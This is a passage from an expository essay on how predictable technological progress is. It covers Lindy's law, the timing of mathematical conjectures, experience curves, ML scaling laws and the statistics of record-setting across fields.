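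Once *t* is several times 1/*K*, the term e^(−*Kt*) is close to zero, which leaves 1/*Kt*. To find the chance of waiting at least *s* more years after *t* years of failure, divide the probability of no success by year *t* + *s* by the probability of no success by year *t*:

P(at least *s* more years) = (1/*K*(*t* + *s*)) / (1/*Kt*) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

The maximum rate *K* cancels out. The chance is one half when *s* = *t*, so the median further wait equals the wait so far. This is *Lindy's law*, which Benoît Mandelbrot named. People usually apply it to things that survive, such as books in print, but here it applies to the absence of a breakthrough.

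The formula gives a one in four chance that success will come within a third of the time already spent (*s* = *t*/3). After 20 years of failure, the median further wait is 20 years and the 25th percentile is about 7. The middle 80% of possible waits runs from about 2 to 180 years, compared with 2 to 46 for the laboratory that knew its rate. Not knowing the rate hardly changes the early dates but makes very long waits much more likely. Statisticians call this a *heavy tail*. Here the tail is so heavy that the average further wait is infinite, so forecasters have to use medians.

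### When Lindy's law misleads

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different argument. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and reasoned that he was probably not seeing it at a special moment in its history. In an earlier version of his critique, the physicist Carlton Caves quotes the resulting forecast, a 50% chance that the wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, or one-third to three times its age. The wall came down 20 years after Gott's visit.

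Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that Gott's reasoning works only for someone who does not know the thing's age. Once they know it, the rule holds only under a *prior* (the probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence) in which the probability density of the total duration *T* is proportional to 1/*T*². This prior has no built-in time scale, so under it no length of wait is more typical than any other. Ord's uniform prior over rates gives the same shape for long waits.

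Most things do have a time scale. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave every dog an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

Another of Caves's examples is closer to a search. By 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for 99 years, and under Lindy's law they had an even chance of going at least another 99 without a title. If all 30 teams had equal chances each year, the probability of a 99-year drought would be only 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016. A forecast should use even a rough count of the competitors, because it gives some information about the rate of success.

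Ord also points out that the derivation allows λ to be arbitrarily close to zero. If the chemists were sure that λ was above some minimum, the tail would eventually become exponential again, and further years of failure would stop lengthening the forecast.

Lindy's law is also unreliable for new projects. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, an older version of the same idea, puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. Davidson points out that, with one trial a year, this gives a new project a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting each month as a trial raises the ten-year figure to 99% for the same project.

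Davidson's remedy is to start from a more sensible estimate, based on how long similar projects have taken. Suppose someone initially thought a project had an even chance of succeeding within 50 years, and it has now failed for 20. Their median estimate of the remaining wait should be about 70 years, whereas Lindy's law gives 20. The two forecasts are close only when the project has been failing for much longer than the original estimate.

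### Luck and ignorance

If the chemists knew that λ was 0.02, they would no longer have to allow for the faster rate, but the middle 80% of outcomes would still run from 5 to 115 years. The remaining spread is due to chance, like the variation in how long it takes to roll a six on a fair die.

If a search succeeds at a known constant rate, the 90th percentile of the wait is about 22 times the 10th, whatever the rate. Under Lindy's law, the ratio is 81. It is larger because the rate is unknown, and data can reduce that uncertainty. For instance, if a search had already produced 25 similar finds at a steady pace, forecasters would know its rate to within roughly 20%.

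Each breakthrough happens only once, so forecasters have to estimate the rate of success from other searches, which may have been easier or harder. Ord shows that a group of searches with different constant rates also has a falling hazard rate, because the easy ones finish first and leave the hard ones. Search times across many technologies can therefore have a heavy tail even if each search had a constant rate.

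### Growing effort

So far the chemists have tested 500 compounds every year. If the number of attempts per year instead grows exponentially from 500 at a rate *g* = 0.5, or about 65% a year, the middle 80% of outcomes runs from 1.4 to 6.4 years rather than from 2 to 46, even though the chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000. The unlucky laboratories gain most, because they are still searching when the pace is fastest.

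If the total number of attempts to date grows as e^(*gt*), raising it from *a* to *b* takes ln(*b*/*a*)/*g* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose forecasters know the number of attempts needed only to within a factor of ten. At *g* = 0.5, the range of dates is then ln(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 years, whether the search needs thousands of attempts or millions. Slower growth widens the range, to about 115 years at 2% a year.

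*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) uses nearly the same formula for research funding, but with growth compounded once a year. At 50% a year, a tenfold range then takes 5.7 years to cross.

The approximation holds when the total number of attempts to date has been growing at the rate *g*, as it will in a field that has expanded steadily for some time. It is less accurate for a new laboratory, which has no past attempts. If the chemists start at 500 attempts a year and need between 1,000 and 10,000, they will succeed between 1.4 and 4.8 years after starting, a gap of 3.4 years. If they need between 10,000 and 100,000, the gap is 4.4 years, which is close to the formula's result.

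If growth stops, the range becomes much wider. In a field that has been growing steadily at *g* = 0.5, the total effort to date equals two years' work at the current pace. If the pace then stays level, reaching ten times that total takes another 18 years instead of the 4.6 it would take with continued growth, and the next tenfold increase takes 180. If effort falls, as it did in antibiotics, the wait is longer still.

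Rapid growth can also cancel out Lindy's law. In an earlier essay in the same series, Cotton-Barratt argues that when people don't know even the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty, each doubling of the total effort is about equally likely to solve it. Suppose Lindy's law holds for attempts, so the median number still needed equals the number already made. If the total number of attempts doubles every 1.4 years, as at *g* = 0.5, the median further wait is 1.4 years, however long people have been failing. Ord likewise finds that the heavy tail disappears if the hazard rate grows exponentially.

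This seems too optimistic for most real problems, and Cotton-Barratt gives some reasons. People can often see that they are not close to a solution. For example, nobody thinks that another $100 will solve nuclear fusion today. A task may also contain a long routine part that no lucky idea can shorten, and some problems may have no solution.

The table gives the years until one search in ten, half, and nine in ten succeed.

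| Search | One in ten | Half | Nine in ten | Last divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One find, known rate, steady effort | 2.1 | 13.9 | 46 | 22 |
| One working compound among 20,000 | 4 | 20 | 36 | 9 |
| Ten equal steps | 12.4 | 19.3 | 28.4 | 2.3 |
| One find, unknown rate, after 20 years of failure | 2.2 | 20 | 180 | 81 |
| One find, known chance per attempt, effort growing at *g* = 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

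In every row, the searchers are equally unable to predict which attempt will succeed. Blindness alone therefore does not determine how widely the dates are spread, so premise 2 is too simple. The number of steps, what people know about the rate, and how fast effort grows matter as much.

### How long mathematicians take to prove conjectures

Mathematical conjectures make a useful real example because it is fairly clear when each one was stated and when it was proved or disproved. In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate for New Scientist that the P versus NP problem had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. The problem is whether a computer can quickly answer every question whose answer it can quickly check. Readers objected that the estimate left out unsolved problems and that there were far more mathematicians than there used to be.

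Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used a list from Wikipedia to study how long conjectures take to prove. They found dates for 144 conjectures, of which 60 were solved and 84 open, and recorded how long each open one had waited so far. If mathematicians stated conjectures at a steady pace and proved them at a constant rate, these unfinished waits would have the same distribution as the finished ones, because when waits are exponential, the time remaining does not depend on the time already passed. The two distributions nearly matched once Hisano and Sornette dropped waits of under 20 years, where they thought the list was missing many conjectures.

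But the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, so most of those on the list were too recent to have had a long wait. This would make long waits look rare whatever the true distribution was. Hisano and Sornette therefore simulated lists of conjectures with the same growth, and adjusted the waiting times until the results resembled the real list, including its proportion of open cases.

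An exponential distribution with a rate of 0.01 a year, which means an average wait of 100 years, fitted the data reasonably well. Three other distributions did too, and there were too few data to choose between them. The typical wait can therefore be estimated much better than the long ones. One of the three was a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. Its median is 67 years, compared with 69 for the exponential, but one wait in ten lasts more than about 310 years, compared with 230 for the exponential.

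*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) used a similar list and handled open conjectures with the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which counts each one as unsolved up to its present age and then leaves it out. Suppose that mathematicians solve one conjecture after 10 years and another after 30, while two more are still open at ages 20 and 40. At 10 years, three of the four remain open. At 30 years, only two are still being counted and one of them remains open, so the estimated share still open is 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8. Leaving out the open conjectures altogether would suggest that every conjecture is solved within 30 years.

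Bergal also found a good exponential fit, with a half-life of 117 years. That implies an average wait of about 169 years, well above Hisano and Sornette's 100. Both lists contain only conjectures that people remember. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, while very hard ones may be famous because they were hard.

Hisano and Sornette put the chance that somebody would solve P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. They say this allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant rate of 0.01 a year also gives 41% over the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. Under a constant rate, those years don't affect the chance of a solution in the remaining 12, which is 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%. If the rate grew by 2% a year from 2012, the chance would be about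 13%. Lindy's law, which ignores the other conjectures, gives 12/53, or 23%.

The problem was still unsolved in late November 2026, according to *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026), although *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports talk of unpublished results. We can't tell from one missed date which forecast was best. The old rate is a poor guide now anyway, because AI has helped to solve dozens of open problems within a few months, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

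The constant rate in the older record is a little surprising, because conjectures differ greatly in difficulty. The easy ones should be resolved first, and the hazard rate for the rest should then decline. But the number of mathematicians was growing over the same period, which should have raised the rate. These effects may have roughly cancelled out, though the data are too thin to confirm this. If they did, the exponential pattern is due as much to the mixture of problems and the growth of the profession as to how little mathematicians could foresee.

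## Why many small improvements can add up to a steady trend

The waits in the previous section mostly ended with a single success. But much of the progress people care about, such as the fall in the price of solar panels, is the combined effect of thousands of small successes. This kind of progress can be steady even if nobody can foresee any of the individual successes. Premise 1 could therefore be true of a technology whose progress is fairly easy to forecast.

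### One component

The economist John Muth worked out the simplest case in 1986. In his model, a product has a single component that costs between 0 and 1. In each attempt, engineers try a new version whose cost is a random number in that range. They keep it if it is cheaper than the current version and discard it otherwise. Failed attempts teach them nothing about what to try next.

After *t* attempts, they have the cheapest of *t* random versions. Its expected cost is

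c(*t*) = 1/(1 + *t*)

which is 1/10 after 9 attempts and 1/100 after 99. The first tenfold reduction takes 9 attempts, the second takes another 90 and the third another 900.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) explains why progress slows in this way. If the current cost is *c*, the next version has a probability *c* of being cheaper. Each improvement halves the cost on average, but improvements become rarer as the cost falls. From the 10th attempt to the 99th, the engineers should expect only two or three improvements.

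In a single search, the cost stays flat for long periods and occasionally drops. After 99 attempts, the standard deviation of the cost is almost as large as its mean, much like that of the waiting time for one rare find. But if the product has 100 such components and the engineers make 99 attempts at each, the standard deviation of the total cost is only about a tenth of its mean, because good and bad luck largely cancel out, as they did in the chain of ten discoveries.

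### Components that interact

In most real products, changing one part affects others. A heavier motor may need a stronger frame. McNerney and colleagues add this to Muth's model by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. List the components that a change to it would affect, including itself.
3. Draw new random costs for everything on the list.
4. Keep the new versions if their total cost is lower than before. Otherwise, go back to the old ones.

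After many attempts, the average cost falls as a power of their number:

cost ∝ *t*^(−1/(γ*d**))

The first quantity in the exponent, γ, measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. For low costs, the chance that a random version costs less than *x* is proportional to *x*^γ. Halving *x* therefore halves that chance when γ = 1, as in Muth's example, and cuts it to a quarter when γ = 2.

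The second quantity, *d**, is the *design complexity*. If a change to any component affects *d* components in all, then *d** is *d*. Interactions slow progress because several costs have to be low together. A random cost between 0 and 1 is below 0.1 one time in ten, but the sum of two such costs is below 0.1 only one time in 200.

*d** is slightly harder to find when some components affect more parts than others. Suppose a change to a pump's casing affects six parts, but a change to its gasket affects only the gasket and the casing. Engineers can make the casing cheaper by changing the gasket, so the casing's number is 2 instead of 6. Each component's number is the fewest parts affected by any change that can improve it, and *d** is the largest of these numbers. The hardest component to improve therefore determines the long-run rate of improvement. The total number of components doesn't affect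 the exponent, although a product with more of them takes longer to settle into the trend.

If γ*d** = 3, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, a fall of about 20%.

| γ*d** | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 6 | 11% | 64 times as many |

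In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building aircraft fell by a constant proportion each time cumulative production doubled. Researchers have since found similar *experience curves* for many products. Costs typically fall by 20% per doubling, so the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th. The model gives the same percentage, which is encouraging but doesn't test the model, because γ is hard to measure and some value of γ*d** would fit any other percentage just as well. The model also depends on the number of attempts, which companies rarely record, so researchers have to assume that attempts grow in line with production.

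### Smooth trends and staircases

The model's most useful result for forecasters is that the total cost falls more steadily when it is spread over several components. McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components each, running each simulation 50,000 times. In the first design, four components tied as the hardest to improve, and the total cost fell fairly smoothly because it was spread over all four. In the second, the hardest component had a number of 4 and the next hardest only 2. The other components soon became so cheap that the hardest one made up nearly all the cost. It seldom improved, but the total dropped sharply when it did, so a graph of the cost looked like a staircase. The third design had two dominant components, and its cost fell less smoothly than the first design's but more smoothly than the second's.

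The simulated engineers were equally blind in all three cases. Whether progress was predictable depended on how many components of similar difficulty shared the remaining cost. This is the strongest theoretical objection to the argument about timing, because a search that completely satisfies premise 1 can still produce a smooth trend.

Record times in the NanoGPT speedrun have improved mostly by modest steps. But if the transformer accounts for most of the gain in machine learning's efficiency, the field's longer history is closer to a few large jumps separated by periods of little progress.

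The engineers in the model never learn anything, and McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. The way the components fit together also never changes, so the model doesn't cover a switch to a different working principle, and by Arthur's test even its largest steps are refinements.

Steady progress can also come from deliberate design, so a steady trend doesn't show that people found the improvements blindly. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) derives steady exponential progress from a model in which inventors combine ideas they already understand. Its example is the Wright brothers, who saw that a flyer, like a cyclist, has to keep adjusting the balance, and who got the idea of moving the wing tips from birds. Measured rates of improvement range from 3% to 65% a year, and Basnet and Magee, like McNerney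 and colleagues, attribute part of the difference to interactions between components. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate a trend without knowing how much came from trial and how much from insight.

### Tests on past data

Researchers can test these trends by making forecasts from the data available at some past date and comparing them with what happened. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for 62 technologies, including transistors, beer and industrial chemicals, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Of the six formulas they compared, Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production, forecast costs best. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was close behind.

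Wright's law and Moore's law do about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows by 65% a year and γ*d** = 3. Wright's law then implies that the cost falls by about 15% every year, the same steady decline that Moore's law describes. A search that slows down with each attempt can therefore still produce steady progress from year to year.

Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected a typical error of about a factor of two for the 2020 forecast and five for the 2030 forecast.

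Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out to predict the size of the errors as well as the costs. They took 53 technologies and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. Their method assumes that the average yearly change will continue, with a random shock each year that later years do not undo. If forecasters use *m* yearly changes to look τ years ahead, the variance of the error is roughly proportional to

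τ + τ²/*m*

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. With *m* = 5, the sum is 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast, so the typical error is about three times as large for the twenty-year forecast. The actual squared errors were about double what this simple version predicted, because good years tended to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

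They then forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their figures imply a price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, with roughly a 5% chance that it would be no lower than in 2013. The standard deviation is a factor of about 2.8 in price, or ten years of progress at the usual rate, so anyone using the trend to predict when panels would reach 15 cents should have allowed about ten years either way. That margin is wide, but it is narrower than the 17-year standard deviation for a single discovery with an average wait of 17 years.

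The same error in a predicted price means a smaller error in the predicted date of reaching that price when a technology improves faster. A twofold price error equals about seven years of progress for solar panels but only about 17 months for transistors, whose cost fell by about 40% a year. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies also tend to be more erratic, which reduces this advantage.

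### Reasons for caution

These tests probably make technology look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop. Our World in Data notes that most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, don't follow Wright's law at all.

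Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and again found little difference between Wright's law and Moore's. But they gave the experience-curve forecasts the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Newer methods may help with this. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) report in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* that their forecasts of how widely a technology will spread are typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead. But the range can still be wide. Their 90% interval for solar power in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

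The trend can also change. Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compared the early stages of growth in many technologies in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*. The cost reduction per doubling of production increased in 35 of 49 cases as growth took off, but the yearly cost reduction increased in only 6 of 19 cases as growth then settled down. When production doubles less often, the same cost reduction per doubling takes longer to achieve.

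People also disagree about whether experience causes costs to fall or falling prices cause people to buy more. The Second World War is a useful test because governments ordered weapons to win the war, not because weapons had become cheap. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, a study described by Our World in Data, found that prices fell as production soared and then fell more slowly once demand shrank. This supports the idea that making more of something lowers its cost, at least for weapons.

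### Trends compared with experts

Despite these problems, simple trends seem to forecast costs better than experts do. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The ranges forecast using Wright's and Moore's laws contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the central estimates from these laws were also closer for five of the six technologies.

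Both methods usually underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, so the underestimates in the six cases may largely share one cause. The forecasts also covered no more than ten years. Experts are sometimes too optimistic as well. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

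Experts may be more useful if they instead rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which researchers use these ratings to find similar technologies and look up how fast they have improved. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Three technologies are too few to establish much, but the result fits the idea that complex designs improve more slowly.

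### Scaling laws

Machine learning has its own steady trend. A language model's *loss* is its average error in predicting the next piece of text, and it falls regularly as developers use larger networks and more data. A formula for this is called a *scaling law*. In their study of model size and data, Hoffmann and colleagues used the form

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of text. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Doubling the number of weights therefore removes about 21% of the second term, and doubling the data removes about 18% of the third. These figures are close to the 20% of a typical experience curve, probably by coincidence.

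Scaling laws can be very accurate. Marin, an open project that builds language models, trained a series called Delphi and published a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2%, although it was based on models that had used 300 times less computation. None of the cost forecasts was nearly as accurate. But the developers used essentially the same method at every size, so they didn't have to discover anything new to train the large model, whereas an experience curve continues only if people keep finding improvements.

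### Abilities that still surprise

Developers care more about what a model can do than about its average error, or loss, and particular abilities are harder to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 (39%). On others it got worse in larger models, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or stayed low and then jumped. The results also depended on experimental details. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in another's.

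The loss can fall smoothly while an ability jumps, partly because the loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions. In this way it resembles the cost of a product with many similar components, whereas a single ability may depend on only one or two components. How people score a task also matters. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If its chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 90%, its chance of solving the problem rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 35%. Lourie and colleagues accept that a different measure can sometimes remove a jump, but cite cases in which it doesn't.

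Some of the difficulty in forecasting may come from comparing models that differ in several ways at once. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues (2026) kept the ratio of training text to weights fixed. They found that a simple law described accuracy well, and used it to forecast the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the training budget. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability when models are trained on the same data, even if their designs differ.

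Forecasts are hardest when small models score close to zero, since there is no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the problems easier by showing small models part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the small models' answers. Scores rose smoothly as the hints increased, much as they did with model size, so the researchers could estimate how a large model would do without hints.

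Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints to forecast one large model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The large model solved 25.9% of the problems. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while the standard method's was 13 points too low. Across three sets of problems, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The researchers left out cases in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero, so 21 points is not the standard method's typical error on all tasks. Still, hints helped most where forecasters previously had almost no evidence.

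Forecasting with hints lets researchers avoid some surprises, but they need a set of problems, and usually worked solutions too. They can't use hints to forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test, or the results of a training method that nobody has invented.

### What a trend leaves out

Experience curves have the same limit. Someone can extend the price trend for solar panels to 2030 without knowing whether the savings will come from thinner cells, cheaper factories or something else. This makes the forecast easy, but it also makes it no help in choosing between those ideas or predicting when any of them will arrive.

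A trend curve can also be drawn only for a product that people already make. Solar cells and nuclear power both came into practical use in the late 1950s. By 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond, the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive. In 1960 neither technology had a long enough record to extrapolate, so forecasters could not have used price trends to tell which would become cheaper.

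Forecasts of new kinds of technology have a worse record than forecasts of established trends. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviews the breakthrough technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* has picked, and judges the forecasts poor. It suggests watching components that have improved rapidly for decades, such as computer chips, because they gradually make new products affordable. That could help predict when a product people can already describe will arrive. It would be less useful for something like a new class of antibiotic, since even a perfectly smooth curve of penicillin's price would not have helped anyone predict when the next class would appear.

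## How advances are spaced in measured records

A price trend does not show when each improvement behind it arrived. To study the timing, researchers need a history of every attempt, including the failures, or at least a date for every advance. Two studies from 2026 use very large histories of this kind, one measured in attempts and the other in years, and they give rather different impressions of how irregular progress is.

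### Nine fields, counted in attempts

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected more than 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks. Each solution had a score, and they counted it as a *record* if it beat every earlier solution to the same task.

| Field | Measure | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 33 | 38,576 |
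| Protein structures | Fit between a model and the data | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| AI benchmarks | Benchmark score | 385 | 10,439 |
| Biomedical contests (DREAM) | Contest score | 70 | 15,529 |
| Data-science contests (Kaggle) | Contest score | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| Data-science contests (TopCoder) | Contest score | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests (MathWorks) | Contest score | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 | Speed on a given circuit | 41 | 589,081 |
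| Wheel-building experiments | Speed of the wheel | 56 | 1,400 |

About 85% of the attempts came from Kaggle, so the evidence is narrower than the total suggests. But Yin and Wang examined each field separately and found much the same patterns in all nine.

They compared the data with two simple models. In one, each attempt is an independent draw from the same range of scores, and nobody learns anything, as in Muth's search for a cheaper component. The *n*th attempt is then a record with probability 1/*n*, because each of the first *n* attempts is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records is

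1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

which comes to about 5 after 100 attempts, 7 or 8 after 1,000 and 10 after 10,000. In the other model, people copy the best solution so far, and every new attempt has the same chance of improving on it. If that chance is 5%, they set about 5 records in 100 attempts and 500 in 10,000. The waits between records are then roughly exponential, like the wait for a single rare drug.

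In all nine fields, the number of records grew faster than ln *n* but slower than *n*, so neither model fits. People did better than random guessing, but records still became harder to set.

The waits also had heavy tails, with most attempts falling in a few long stretches without a record. Yin and Wang found that the current stretch stayed a roughly constant fraction of all attempts so far. If waits had a typical length, that fraction would shrink as attempts accumulated. Random draws would also produce heavy tails, because after *n* draws the chance that the next *w* set no record is *n*/(*n* + *w*), the same formula as Lindy's law. The heavy tails are therefore evidence against a constant chance of success, but not against random search.

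The third pattern counts against both models. In each, the number of attempts since the last record does not affect how many more the next will take. In the data, tasks with a recent record tended to get another sooner than tasks that had gone a long time without one. A forecaster can use this to predict the near term. The long term is harder to predict than either model implies, because tasks in the same field have record counts that diverge widely over time. If records were independent, the variance of their number could not exceed the mean, so an average of 100 records would have a standard deviation of at most 10. In the data, the standard deviation grew roughly in proportion to the mean.

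Some of this could reflect differences between tasks. As with Ord's mixture of easy and hard searches, a long wait may only mean that the task is hard. Such a mixture would also make the number of records vary enormously from task to task. This can't be the whole explanation, because with constant chances the number of records would grow in proportion to *n*. Still, the link between past and future waits need not come from anything that happens during the search.

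### A model of refinements and resets

Yin and Wang's own explanation is that people mix two kinds of attempt. In their model, a solution has many components, each with a score between 0 and 1. In an *incremental refinement*, someone replaces one component of the best solution with a random new version. If it is better, they keep it and move to the next component; otherwise, they try the same component again. In a *radical reset*, they draw new random scores for every component at once. Each attempt has a fixed probability of being a reset and is otherwise a refinement.

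Here is a short run with three equally important components:

| Attempt | Kind | Component scores | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First solution | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.4 | Record |
| 2 | Refine component 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.1 | No record |
| 3 | Refine component 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.6 | Record |
| 4 | Refine component 2 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 | 2.1 | Record |
| 5 | Refine component 3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.6 | No record |
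| 6 | Reset | 0.4, 0.9, 0.5 | 1.8 | No record |
| 7 | Refine component 3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 | 2.0 | No record |
| 8 | Reset | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 2.4 | Record |

Attempts 3 and 4 both set records because success at component 1 moved the search to component 2, which was poor and easy to improve. The search then stalled at component 3. Records cluster in the model because each success moves the search to a new component, and long waits occur when the current component happens to be good already.

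The length of a stall follows from the argument about random draws. When the search reaches a new component, its current version is a single draw. After *q* failed refinements, it is the best of *q* + 1 draws, so the next version beats it with probability 1/(*q* + 2), exactly as in Laplace's rule of succession. Resets offer a second way out of the stall. With *n* attempts so far and *q* since the last record, Yin and Wang's result is approximately

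P(no record in the next *w* attempts) ≈ *q*/(*q* + *w*) × *n*/(*n* + *w*)

When *n* is much larger than *q*, the second factor hardly matters at first, so the wait for the next record roughly follows Lindy's law, counted from the last record instead of from the start of the search. Suppose people have made 10,000 attempts at a task. If the last record came 5 attempts ago, there is an even chance of another within about 5 more. If it came 50 attempts ago, there is an even chance of another within about 50 more, and a one-in-ten chance that it will take more than 430 attempts.

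The model's prediction for the number of records is also about right. The predicted number grows in proportion to *n*/ln *n*, so going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 multiplies it by about 7.5. The number would grow by a factor of 1.3 if attempts were random draws, and by a factor of 10 if every attempt had the same chance of success.

These predictions hardly depend on how often people make resets. Yin and Wang regard this as a strength, because it would explain why such different fields look alike. But it also means we can't tell from the patterns how much progress came from resets. The predictions hold for any share of refinements above zero, including 100%, so a field with no radical innovation could produce the same three regularities.

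The study has limited bearing on breakthroughs because it counts any improvement as a record, however small, and most records in its model are refinements. The model also assumes that the results of resets vary more than all the refinements put together, so a new approach can overtake a mature one at once. The first diffusion models did not immediately overtake mature approaches.

### Open and closed contests

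The programming contests show in the most detail how people set records. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) studied the 19 contests, each a week long, that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. The problems were too hard to solve exactly in the time available, so entrants looked for good approximate solutions. After scoring an entry, the organisers normally published its code, which anyone could copy.

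About 6% of entries took the lead. Miu and colleagues compared each entry's code with the leader's, calling small changes *tweaks* and large ones *leaps*. Entrants submitted two or three tweaks for every leap, but among the entries that took the lead, tweaks outnumbered leaps by 16 to 1. A tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But a successful leap improved the score about 11 times as much as a successful tweak on average, so leaps contributed roughly 40% of the total improvement despite making up 6% of the successes.

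In the six earliest contests, entrants could see one another's code from the start, but later contests hid it for the first two days. Yin and Wang used this difference to test their model's prediction that records should come faster when people can refine the best solution instead of only their own. They found that open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases over the same interval. The rate also rose within the later contests once the organisers revealed the code.

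The open and hybrid contests took place in different years and set different problems, so the comparison is not a true experiment. It also does not show that scores improved 2.3 times as fast, because when everyone can build on the leader, people may divide the same improvement into more and smaller steps, each of which counts as a record.

Access to the best solution seems to matter in other contests too. In data-science contests where entrants kept their solutions private, the current leader continued to set records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/*n*, as it would for random draws. The past rate of records is therefore a poor guide to the future rate if people start or stop sharing their work.

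### Electronic components, counted in years

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tracked capabilities such as the clock speed of memory chips, using the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser, which list about 1.74 million electronic components. For each year they took the level that only the best 1% of new products exceeded, and they defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted a rise in the frontier of more than about 26% between one observed year and the next as a substantial advance.

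"Punctuated equilibrium" is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of little change interrupted by short bursts. In 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong chose by hand, 49 of 63 bursts (77.8%) lasted a single year. They also found that in three-year windows that began with an advance, an average of 79.3% of the gain came in the first year.

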